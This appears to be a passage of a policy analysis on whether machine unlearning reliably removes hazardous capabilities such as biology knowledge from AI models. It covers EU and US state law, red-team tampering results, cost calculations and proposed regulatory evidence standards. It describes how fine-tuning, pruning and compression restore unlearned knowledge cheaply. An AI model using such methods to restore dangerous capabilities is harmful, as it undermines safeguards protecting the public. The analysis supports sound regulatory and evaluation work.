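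Listing a method as a research priority implies that it isn't ready to be relied on. The Singapore report repeats Casper and colleagues' finding on tamper-resistant methods. It also notes that developers rarely test open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning before release, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Its proposal for shared filters looks more practical in the near term. Developers could share tools that keep weapons-related text and child abuse material out of training data, since none gains commercially from including such material.

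Neither report sets rules. The first makes no policy recommendations, and the second describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. But a developer who claims in 2026 that unlearning has made an open-weight model safe would contradict both reports, and would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the problem.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with it. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from the duties for these models, which Tse and colleagues summarise as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting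 serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity protections.

The code comes closer than the American laws to addressing recoverability directly. It calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, taking into account how the developer will release the model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and holding back the weights at first. The list is open-ended, so a developer could propose unlearning.

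A developer who says "We unlearned it" would therefore be naming a safeguard without showing that it is adequate. For a model available only through chat, the developer might meet the standard with evidence that prompts don't bring the capability back. For an open-weight model, the reference to fine-tuning attacks matters much more. RMU would be very hard to defend on the published evidence. A developer using a newer method such as CIR would have a better case, but would need results for its own model, since most published tests use models of eight or nine billion parameters.

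The developer has to give its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. On the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so no one has had much time to establish how much robustness is enough.

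The code leaves unclear who is responsible when someone else restores the capability. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines suggest asking whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. An attack that costs $100 would fall far short of that, even if it restored everything the developer had unlearned. The attacker might break other laws but would probably not become a provider under this test. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled.

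### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law does not specify how robust the safeguards must be. A company whose framework relied on unlearning could therefore meet the publishing duty by describing what it did, even if the unlearning were easy to reverse.

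The law's ban on misleading statements is more demanding. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Whether a claim of unlearning breaks this rule would depend heavily on its wording.

Suppose a developer reports that unlearning lowered its model's WMDP biology score to 27%. That statement is true if the score is accurate. The same score can't support the much stronger claim "We removed the model's ability to help create biological weapons." If the developer made that claim and published the weights without testing for relearning, it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, because so many published results show unlearned capabilities being recovered. If it had tested and found that the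 capability came back, it would also struggle to show good faith. The narrower statement about the score could also mislead if the developer presented it as proof that the open-weight model was safe and left out a failed tampering test. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so these are interpretations of the text, not settled law.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the ban. The definition covers a model's contribution to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It excludes risks from information publicly available from other sources in much the same form. A developer accused of exaggerating its unlearning might therefore argue that the facts were already in textbooks. That defence would be weaker if the model combined scattered facts into expert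 advice, the ability that multiple-choice tests measure least well.

The state's attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require an official to attack a model before release, so a false claim could go unnoticed until an outsider or an employee exposed it. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely to know about a failed test that the company didn't disclose.

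New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, easily reversed unlearning could have counted directly against a release. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. As in California, a developer could probably meet its disclosure duty by describing its unlearning accurately. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which could give the state more expertise to question such a description.

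Illinois' SB 315 uses audits to check developers. How much an audit would reveal about unlearning depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass a company that promised to apply unlearning and did so, even if the capability could be brought back. To test for that, the auditor would need the model's weights and permission to alter them. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of full access for audits of open-weight models, and consider tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before release.

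### Guidance on misuse

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second public draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The draft recommends that developers anticipate how someone might misuse a model, measure that risk, and make sure they have managed it before release. Unlearning could be part of that work but would not be enough on its own, because a developer who tested only the model as released would miss what an attacker could do by altering open weights. The guidance does not provide for anyone to check whether developers follow it.

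China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also issued guidance that covers open models. Tse and colleagues report that it calls on developers and open-source communities to disclose risks, specify prohibited uses and tell users about their security responsibilities. These measures would help honest users who might otherwise assume that unlearning survives fine-tuning or compression, but a list of prohibited uses won't stop someone who intends to restore the capability.

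Where officials don't test the models, outside researchers may be the only people who check a developer's claim. Open weights make this possible, but Casper and colleagues note that several major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some licences contain language that obstructs safety testing. Under such terms, a researcher might need legal advice before fine-tuning a model to test an unlearning claim, although an attacker could ignore the licence and fine-tune it anyway.

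## What evidence should a regulator demand?

A regulator judging an unlearning claim can learn more from an attack that works than from one that fails. If testers restore the capability for $80, then restoring it costs at most $80. If they spend $80 and fail, a different attack might still work for $10. With c(a) for the cost of a successful attack a, the true cost of recovery is

c* = min over all successful attacks a of c(a)

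Testers try only some of the possible attacks, so failed attacks set no lower limit on c*, though a successful one can lower their estimate of it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that, given enough effort, tests of any capability can show that a model can do at least a certain amount, but can't establish the most it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort put into getting the model to do it.

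Counting failures can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a developer runs an attack 50 times and it never works. If every run has the same chance p of success, the highest p consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

If an attack fails 50 times in a row, its true success rate could easily be 2%, since an attack with that rate would do so more than a third of the time. An attacker who ran it 200 times would then have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

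Even 3,000 failures would limit the success rate of that one attack only, and an adaptive attacker would choose another, as happened with RMU.

### What testers miss when they use only prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompt attacks with tampering on the same models. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions per method during training. With one more model, released by the TAR team, they had 65. They tried five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. The tampering attacks included disturbing the activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning, in one case on ordinary encyclopedia text.

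To compare the methods before any attack, they gave each model M′ an unlearning score relative to the original model M:

S = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) ÷ [W(M) − W(random)]

W is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and U is a measure of general ability, half of which is the score on a test of written conversation. The original model scores 0, and a model that does no better than guessing on the biology questions but has lost no general ability scores 1. The table gives results for the best version from each method.

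| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (imitates a model ignorant of the subject) | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J (projects activations) | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
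| RMU trained against disturbed activations | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on circuit breaking gained only two points, so a tester with only prompts would have thought the method close to perfect. Tampering gained 40 points, a recovery fraction of 91%. TAR resisted tampering far better, but its models often struggled to write fluently, and Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable for that reason. A regulator who looked only at resistance to tampering could approve a model that no longer works properly.

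Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took 16 training steps or fewer, but their appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50. This discrepancy doesn't affect their most striking result, that a single step on non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless papers could hardly teach a model that much. Some of the longer runs used hazardous text, however, and the study had no never-trained baseline, so part of the gain in those runs may be new learning.

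Che and colleagues' results are also useful for closed models, where the worry is a prompt that nobody has thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models they tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Che and colleagues compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for several times its expected load. If fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back, an unknown prompt will probably fail too, but the secret attack recovered more than fine-tuning on the other five models, so this safety margin isn't always large enough.

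The evidence for this is narrower than it looks, since all 65 models descend from one original and most are snapshots of the same few training runs. Tampering results also transferred poorly between tests. WMDP scores correlated with scores on the institute's own biology test at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. After correcting for that correlation, Che and colleagues found that the results of most kinds of tampering on WMDP did little to predict how a model would do on the other test.

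### What a submission should contain

Casper and colleagues note that nobody has yet established standard procedures for testing open-weight models under tampering. The table lists what a regulator could ask for. Requirements marked "inference" follow from the failure listed beside them rather than from a proposal in the literature.

| Requirement | Failure behind it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that names the capability, actor, access, budget and date | "Unlearned" can mean anything from not answering to not knowing | Inference |
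| Results on held-out facts and against a never-trained baseline | New learning during an attack can look like recovered knowledge | Deeb and Roger |
| Several classes of tampering, including harmless changes | Compression alone restored about 80% of what gradient ascent had suppressed | Tse and colleagues |
| Independent testers who have the weights and design attacks for this defence | TAR and RepNoise failed when outsiders changed random details of the original tests | Tse and colleagues on access, Barez and colleagues on adversarial testing |
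| A curve of recovery against cost | Two models with equally low scores can take very different effort to restore | Existing proposal for prompt attacks; inference for tampering |
| Practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions | Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions | Inference |
| New tests as attacks get cheaper | The TAR team cut its claim from 5,000 steps to "hundreds" after an outside test | Inference |
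| Publication of failed tests | One of ten leading open-weight developers reported testing a tampered model | Casper and colleagues, who call for open evaluations |

A developer's claim that a capability has been removed should specify which attackers it covers. Bengio and colleagues write that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. A claim that ordinary users cannot restore the capability may therefore be true without covering those attackers. The claim also needs a numerical limit on recovery. Barez and colleagues point out that privacy law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while tests of unlearning give only probabilities. A safety regulator can avoid that mismatch by stating in advance how much recovery is too much.

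**Facts and baselines.** Published held-out tests are too small for a regulator's purposes. Xiao and colleagues had about 30 held-out biology questions. For a model that is guessing, the margin of error on n four-option questions is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n)

which comes to 15 percentage points for 30 questions. Getting it down to three points takes about 800. The comparison with a baseline has a catch as well, because finding no difference between two models doesn't prove that they are the same. A regulator should set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and make the developer show that the real gap is smaller.

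**Classes of tampering.** Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of change that tests of an open-weight model should cover: fine-tuning, activation steering, direct edits, pruning, compression, distillation, merging with another model, and planting a backdoor. Testing many kinds of tampering is more informative than testing many prompt attacks. In Che and colleagues' data, the success rates of different prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a second prompt attack added little information. Tampering attacks were more weakly correlated. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of hostile and harmless changes, and measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering.

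The UK AI Security Institute's secret attack is a good model for independent testing, because nobody could tune a defence against it. Testers also need the original weights and a full account of the unlearning method. A real attacker may have neither, but the developer can't count on that for the life of the model. Testers should report the worst run as well as the average.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots a curve of the share of prompt attacks that have succeeded against the average computation used per prompt, then uses it to find the computation needed to reach a chosen level of risk. A regulator could replace the success rate with the recovery fraction and computation with dollars. When no attack reaches the chosen level within the budget, the paper records the required computation as infinite, which would be dangerous in a regulatory file. An accurate entry would be "Not reached by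 these attacks for $5,000". Regulators would also have to settle on a unit, since Casper and colleagues find that researchers variously count tokens, training steps, computation or effort.

A regulator should demand tests on practical tasks, because multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model can rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless knowledge, or whether the capability comes back over long conversations. Barez and colleagues want testers to check for both. Human experts should mark at least a sample of the written answers, because *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites evidence that scores can change when a different AI judge marks the same answers, and that a judge is more generous to a model whose mistakes resemble its own.

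**Retesting.** Once the weights are public, a later test can only warn people and inform the next release, so the safety margin has to be there at the start. If the cost of an attack halves every h years, protection worth R dollars after T years requires

R × 2^(T/h)

on the day of release. Suppose the cost halves every two years, an invented rate. Keeping it above $100,000 for four years would then take $400,000 at release.

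### A submission that falls short

Suppose a regulator allows the release of a powerful open-weight model only if restoring its unlearned biology knowledge would cost an attacker at least $100,000. A developer reports that unlearning cut the model's WMDP biology score from 74% to 27%, that 50 jailbreak attempts failed, and that its own fine-tuning attacks raised the score to only 33% on average. Outside testers with access to the weights then find an attack that raises the score to 70% for $80 of computing time. These figures are invented, but $80 is close to Maiwald and colleagues' highest estimate for restoring a filtered protein model.

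The recovery fraction is 43/47, or 91%, and the shortfall is

$100,000 ÷ $80 = 1,250 times

The developer's failed jailbreaks and 33% average do not offset the result of the $80 attack. If the developer blocked that attack, the next best one might cost ten times as much, but that $800 would still be only 1/125 of the required $100,000.

The developer could object that $80 leaves out labour and data. Adding $10,000 for an engineer's time and $30,000 for specialist text brings the cost to $40,080, which falls short by a factor of only two and a half. How the regulator counts costs matters more here than any plausible improvement in the method. It should count the data only if the attack needs it, and the labour only for the first attacker, since others can download the restored model. Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost "tens of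 dollars", and that it isn't clear whether obtaining the data would hold an attacker back.

### What a passing file would look like

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the same model, a passing one might run as follows:

1. Until the end of 2028, a person with no training in biology who has the weights and $100,000 cannot use this model to get dangerous help with a listed set of tasks.
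2. On held-out facts and on those tasks, the model does no better than a comparable model that never saw the hazardous material, within a margin fixed in advance.
3. Under every listed class of tampering, and at every budget up to $100,000, it improves no faster than that never-trained model.
4. The never-trained model itself stays below the danger threshold after $100,000 of tampering.
5. Independent teams with the weights, the original model and the full budget have tried to refute steps 2 to 4 and failed.

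Step 4 is easy to overlook, and even perfect unlearning could fail it. Steps 2 and 3 show that the capability was removed, but an attacker can still teach the model the missing subject, as the protein-model study showed. Step 4 therefore depends on the data being scarce or the skill being hard to teach, and neither is a property of the unlearning.

Step 5 is weaker than it sounds. If three teams all fail, the calculation used for the 50 failed runs gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. Getting that limit down to 5% would take 59 teams. A regulator is unlikely to pay for that many, so the file also needs an explanation of why recovery should be hard, which testers can test directly. For a filtered model, the explanation could be that the hazardous material was left out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that would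 let a developer show it had left out certain data, but say producing them for a large model is too expensive at present.

The argument also rests on assumptions about data prices, future attacks and what the tasks represent. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases built on tests often leave such assumptions unexamined, and that effective regulation needs developers to state them. A regulator could then revisit them if, for example, someone published a dataset that the developer had assumed would stay scarce.

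A chat-only model could pass with much less evidence. O'Brien and colleagues see tamper resistance as a step towards safety cases for closed models based on inability, which argue that the model lacks the capability altogether. For open-weight models, they describe filtering and circuit breaking as "useful – but not unbreakable". If fine-tuning restores a closed model's knowledge, the developer can still rely on monitoring and account bans, as long as it says so and the regulator tests those safeguards too.

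### Assuming that the capability will come back

A regulator could avoid most of this by assuming that unlearning will fail and judging an open-weight model with the capability restored. The developer usually still has the model from before unlearning, so nobody has to search for a recovery attack. Testers can train away that model's refusals, strengthen it as an attacker would, and measure how much it helps with hazardous tasks. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing open-weight models with their safeguards in place and with them removed. It reports finding no public evidence that developers run comprehensive tests with the safeguards removed.

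If the strengthened model stays below the danger threshold, the developer can release the weights, and the quality of the unlearning hardly matters. Otherwise, the developer withholds them. Özcan and colleagues likewise want release decisions tied to concrete, testable criteria, and release deferred where safety isn't possible. This rule also removes an incentive that worries Casper and colleagues, who warn that without common tampering tests, developers may add superficial safeguards just to do well on evaluations.

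Under this rule, testers may still fail to bring out everything the strengthened model can do, so their result is only a lower limit on its capability. But they no longer have to prove that a hidden capability is unreachable, which is harder. Filtered models have no earlier version with the knowledge, so testers would have to fine-tune them on the missing material, up to the budget in the claim.

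A more serious objection is that the rule gives no credit for unlearning that works. The regulator would treat a developer who found a way to remove knowledge permanently the same as one who had done nothing, so developers would have little reason to look for such a method. The rule would also be too strict for a chat-only model, whose users can't tamper with it. The regulator could fix both problems by presuming recovery only for open weights and letting the developer overturn that presumption with evidence that meets all the requirements above. This remedy is an inference, not an established policy. On the published evidence, no unlearning method could meet those requirements for a model dangerous enough to need unlearning.

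### Cost, hazards and who should test

Presuming recovery also saves money, because only models that cross the threshold before unlearning would need the full set of tests. Testing eight classes of tampering, for example, with ten variants of each and five random seeds per variant, would take 400 runs. At $80 a run that is $32,000, which a large developer could easily afford but a university laboratory might not. At $8,000 a run, for a much larger model, it would be $3.2 million. Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing takes too much compute to be practical and that nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant. Single attacks take little compute, however. In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning took fewer passes through the model than any of the automated prompt searches.

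The never-trained baseline is the most expensive piece of evidence because it can require a second pretraining run. A regulator could accept a pair of smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but the results might not carry over to the full-size model. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether hazardous capabilities are easier or harder to restore in larger filtered models.

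Some tests are dangerous because a successful attack restores the model's hazardous capability, and a realistic attack may require hazardous text. Testers should work on secured machines and delete the restored models afterwards. When a model fails a test, the public report can give the type of tampering, its cost and how much of the capability came back, which is enough for anyone deciding whether to trust the claim. The attack's settings and data should go only to the regulator and to developers whose models have the same weakness.

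Developers know their own models best and can test early, but they also decide when to stop looking and have some reason to stop early. A commercial auditor that the developer chooses and pays has some reason to do the same. Government institutes are better able to handle classified or hazardous material, though few have the staff to test every release. The developer could run the standard tests, while the regulator assigns an outside team, at the developer's expense, to design new attacks. That team should not tell the developer in advance what it will try.
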